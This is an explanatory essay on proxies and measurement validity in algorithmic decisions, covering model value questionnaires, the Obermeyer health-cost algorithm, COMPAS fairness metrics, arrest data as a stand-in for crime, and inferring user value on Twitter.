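When a model's value scores fail to predict its conduct, the questionnaire may be bad, or the model may have no such value to measure. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by checking whether the model behaves consistently. They could put it in many situations where helping someone conflicts with another goal, such as finishing a task or pleasing its operator, and have people record whether it helps.

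| Conduct across situations | Questionnaire scores | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Predict it | The questionnaire works for this purpose |
| Consistent | Do not predict it | The questionnaire is bad |
| Inconsistent | Stable | The model lacks a general value, or the situations test it badly |

Guardedness fits the second row because people's ratings show fairly stable differences in how cautious models are, but the models' self-descriptions don't reflect these differences. The replies that Song and colleagues studied fit the third row because the models' preferences did not group by value, though differences in phrasing could have hidden such a grouping.

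A model that behaves inconsistently needs a further check. Researchers could train a copy of it to care about helping, using reasons and advice but no questionnaire items, and put the copy in the same situations. If the copy helps consistently, the situations can detect the value, and the original model probably lacks it. If the copy's conduct is as erratic as the original's, the training may have failed or the situations may be poor tests, so the result would not show that the original lacks the value.

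For people, researchers also have to consider obstacles. The man who never visits his friends may value friendship but lack the time. His high score was probably right if he starts visiting them when a change in his working hours gives him time, but there is good reason to doubt the score if he still stays at home and nothing else is keeping him there.

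## When a proxy fails, what exactly was wrong?

Researchers who doubt a man's benevolence score can watch him for another year before deciding what it means. A hospital or a court usually has to act on a score straight away, and if the score misleads, somebody may miss treatment or stay in jail. People then tend to say that the proxy was bad or the algorithm was biased, which could mean any of three things:

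- Everyone agrees on the construct, but the indicator tracks it poorly.
- People disagree about the construct itself.
- The construct should not have governed the decision, however well anyone measures it.

One way to tell these faults apart is to imagine that the score's designers had perfect data. If the only problem was a poor indicator, they could replace it and the complaint would disappear. People who disagree about the construct would still disagree, because they want to measure different things. Someone who thinks the decision should rest on other grounds would object just as much to a perfect score.

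### Health costs in place of health need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

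Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A developer who checked only costs would have found little wrong.

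The proxy failed because the link between cost and need differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get different treatment from them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

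To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
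| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. Obermeyer and colleagues also ran a simulation that raised the share from 17.7% to 46.5%. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. But the simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, which nobody could have known in advance, and it never moved sicker white patients up. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new algorithm could achieve.

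The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to an index of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the study's conclusions misleading because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. The hospital's doctors did help decide who enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%.

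### More data can make a proxy worse

Giving a model more information can make it worse at finding sick patients, although developers often assume that extra information can only improve a prediction. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 variables, including past spending and demographics, and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so including it favours patients who already get plenty of care.

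Sometimes developers can instead model how the proxy goes wrong. Many people with diabetes have no diagnosis, partly because they lack insurance and rarely see a doctor. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes a model in which the threshold for getting a diagnosis depends on insurance. This model predicted diabetes better than ordinary regression on the diagnoses did.

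The hospital's main mistake was using a poor indicator, because the programme was meant for the patients with the greatest needs and nobody claimed that "need" meant cost. But the programme was also meant to save money, and a manager who cared only about that could argue that cost was the right target. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) finds that the hospital could reduce the racial disparity without losing accuracy if accuracy means predicting illness, but finds no evidence of this if it means predicting cost. Need was itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit, and an imperfect one, because an extra nurse may do little for the sickest patient.

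### Two meanings of a fair risk score

Northpointe's COMPAS tool scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants with the label went on to reoffend.

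Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why both could be right. Her argument uses four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- Precision, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders without the label.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders with the label.

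In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and pN(1 − FNR) of them have the label. For each of these correct labels there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

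| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reoffenders with the label | 300 of 500 | 180 of 300 |
| Non-reoffenders with the label | 200 of 500 | 120 of 700 |
| Precision | 300/500 = 0.6 | 180/300 = 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | about 0.17 |

A developer could lower A's false positive rate to B's only by raising precision in A or missing more of A's reoffenders. If the score still labeled 300 reoffenders in A, it could label only 86 people who did not reoffend. Precision in A would rise to 0.78, so the label would mean a much higher risk in A than in B. If precision stayed at 0.6, the score would miss 74% of A's reoffenders. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would avoid this conflict. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

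Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, not about how to measure it. They call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways, depending on the context. Equal precision reflects the idea that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, and equal error rates the idea that mistakes should fall equally on both groups. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate this openly as a choice between values, because defendants and their families can hardly take part in a debate about formulas.

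Their diagnosis fits the dispute well. Both sides could accept all the figures above and still disagree, whereas in the hospital case the manufacturer changed its target once it saw the evidence on illness. But choosing a different metric doesn't always mean having a different idea of fairness. If a high-risk label adds ten months to a sentence, Chouldechova's method implies that non-reoffenders in A serve on average 10 × (0.40 − 0.17) = 2.3 months more than those in B. If the label instead leads to a place in a drug treatment programme, the same gap means that more people in A get help they might not need. Someone with a single idea of fairness could reasonably worry about false positives in the first case and about reoffenders who miss out on treatment in the second.

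In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) doubt that designers should have to satisfy any such formula. They argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups, and can leave every group worse off. This supports Jacobs and Wallach's claim that values are at stake, but it also means a court need not choose between ProPublica's metric and Northpointe's.

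### When arrest stands for crime

Northpointe defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Police never find out about many crimes, and they sometimes arrest innocent people, so arrest is a poor indicator of offending. If half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%. A developer who tests the score on arrests will then face the fairness conflict Chouldechova described, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

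Jacobs and Wallach conclude that COMPAS can only make racist policing worse. This is plausible for drug and traffic offences, where ethnic minorities face a higher risk of arrest, but violent crime is more complicated. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, studied about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states. Within each state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Much of that gap arose because arrest rates were lower in places with larger shares of Black offenders. The data cover only crimes police knew about, but they show that the bias varies by offence and place, so no single correction will remove it.

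Better prediction of arrests would not necessarily mean better prediction of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person living there has probably committed fewer crimes, since police there catch a larger share of crimes. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime. Nobody observes all crime, so the researchers could show this only with simulated offending. The result reversed when they assumed that people in heavily policed areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

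Even if a score predicted crime perfectly, people could still object to using it in sentencing. COMPAS considers whether a defendant has criminal associates and got into trouble as a child. Younger people also tend to have a higher risk of rearrest. A judge who sentenced by risk might therefore give a 19-year-old more time than a 45-year-old for the same burglary, although many people consider youth a reason for leniency. If a sentence should fit what someone has done, the risk of future crime is the wrong basis for it, and making the score more accurate would not change that. In a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus similarly argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many of the ethical concerns about the criminal legal system unsolved.

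This objection is weaker for decisions that require a prediction. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial has to estimate the danger to the public with or without a score, and an accurate score could lead the judge to release people they would otherwise wrongly fear. The objection is weaker still when officials use the score to offer treatment.

### What do users value?

Social media companies choose what to show people largely by predicting engagement, such as clicks and replies. But people also reply to posts that make them angry, and watch addictive videos they would rather avoid. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to infer which notifications Twitter users valued. They treated value as a latent variable, V, which is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 otherwise, and estimated it from many behaviours.

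To connect the behaviours to value, they used an anchor variable, which is a behaviour whose meaning the designers think they know. Their anchor, A, was clicking "See less often" on a notification, and they assumed that nobody does this to a notification they value. In the simplest version of the method, for any other behaviour B,

P(V = 0 | B) = P(A = 1 | B) / P(A = 1 | V = 0).

Suppose users value half of their notifications and click "See less often" on 1% of all notifications, always ones they don't value. The click rate among unvalued notifications is then 2%. If the rate among notifications that users replied to is 0.2%, then 0.2/2 = 10% of the replied-to notifications were unvalued and 90% were valued.

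This version assumes that people are equally likely to reject an unvalued notification whatever else they have done with it. In practice, people often open a notification before they can tell that they don't want it. If the rejection rate among opened notifications were 3%, the formula would imply that 150% of them were unvalued. Milli and colleagues' simplest model gave impossible results like this for almost every behaviour. Their final model let the chance of rejection depend on whether the user had clicked on or opened the notification. In that model, the probability that a user valued a notification was 65% after a click, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply.

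The final model still assumes that a user who chooses "See less often" did not value the notification, whatever she did beforehand. This assumption would fail for a woman who enjoys a friend's posts but gets too many notifications. Addictive videos are a bigger problem, because someone hooked on them may never ask to see fewer, and the model would then infer that he values them. The anchor works best for things that people know they don't want. The model also needs starting guesses, including that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen.

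Milli and colleagues' main evidence for the model is that it ranks behaviours sensibly, with a reply counting for more than a click. This is weak support, because they had revised the model after an earlier version gave implausible results. They recommend comparing its estimates with surveys of what users value, and checking whether people complain or leave when the platform relies on it. A year later, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) still listed better measures of values, and feedback that does not come from behaviour, among the field's open problems.

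Stray and colleagues also raise a problem that better inference cannot solve. A user with an eating disorder may want dieting videos that are likely to harm her. A recommender that measured her wants perfectly would show her more of them, so its designers have to decide whether her wants should determine what she sees. If they argue that "value" should mean what is good for her, they are disagreeing about the construct.

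### What the five views would recommend

Operationalists would rename the scores and give the two fairness metrics different names. Doctors who saw "predicted cost" would be less likely to assume that it showed how ill a patient was, and judges who saw "predicted rearrest" might ask about policing. Renaming is easy and useful, but as with the bank's two fairness scales, it can't settle what anyone should do.

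A representational theorist would check whether the order of the scores matches the order of the things they stand for. Cost fails this check because sicker Black patients often had the same scores as healthier white ones. Counting illnesses is better, but it ignores their severity, as counting symptoms of depression does. A COMPAS score of 8 also doesn't necessarily mean twice the risk of a 4.

Specialists in validity are most useful when an indicator is poor. They would test the scores against evidence that the algorithm did not use, separately for each group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests and diagnoses. They would disagree about whether using a score unjustly in sentencing makes the score itself less valid. Jacobs and Wallach would say it does, because they follow Messick in counting consequences as part of validity. Borsboom would judge validity separately from consequences,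 and a court has good reason to do the same, because it needs to know whether to fix the score or stop using it.

When people disagree about the construct, advocates of participation would involve those affected, including defendants, victims and patients. Victims may care most about the reoffenders a score misses, and defendants about false alarms, so they may not agree, but the discussion would at least make the choice public. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, points out that choosing a measure is already a governance decision, usually made out of sight.

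Critics of scoring would ask whether the decision needs a number at all. They have a strong case against basing criminal sentences on predicted crimes, and they would expect a better estimate of "value" to make it easier for a platform to replace its users' own judgement. But people who decide without a score are biased too, and the hospital's doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias.
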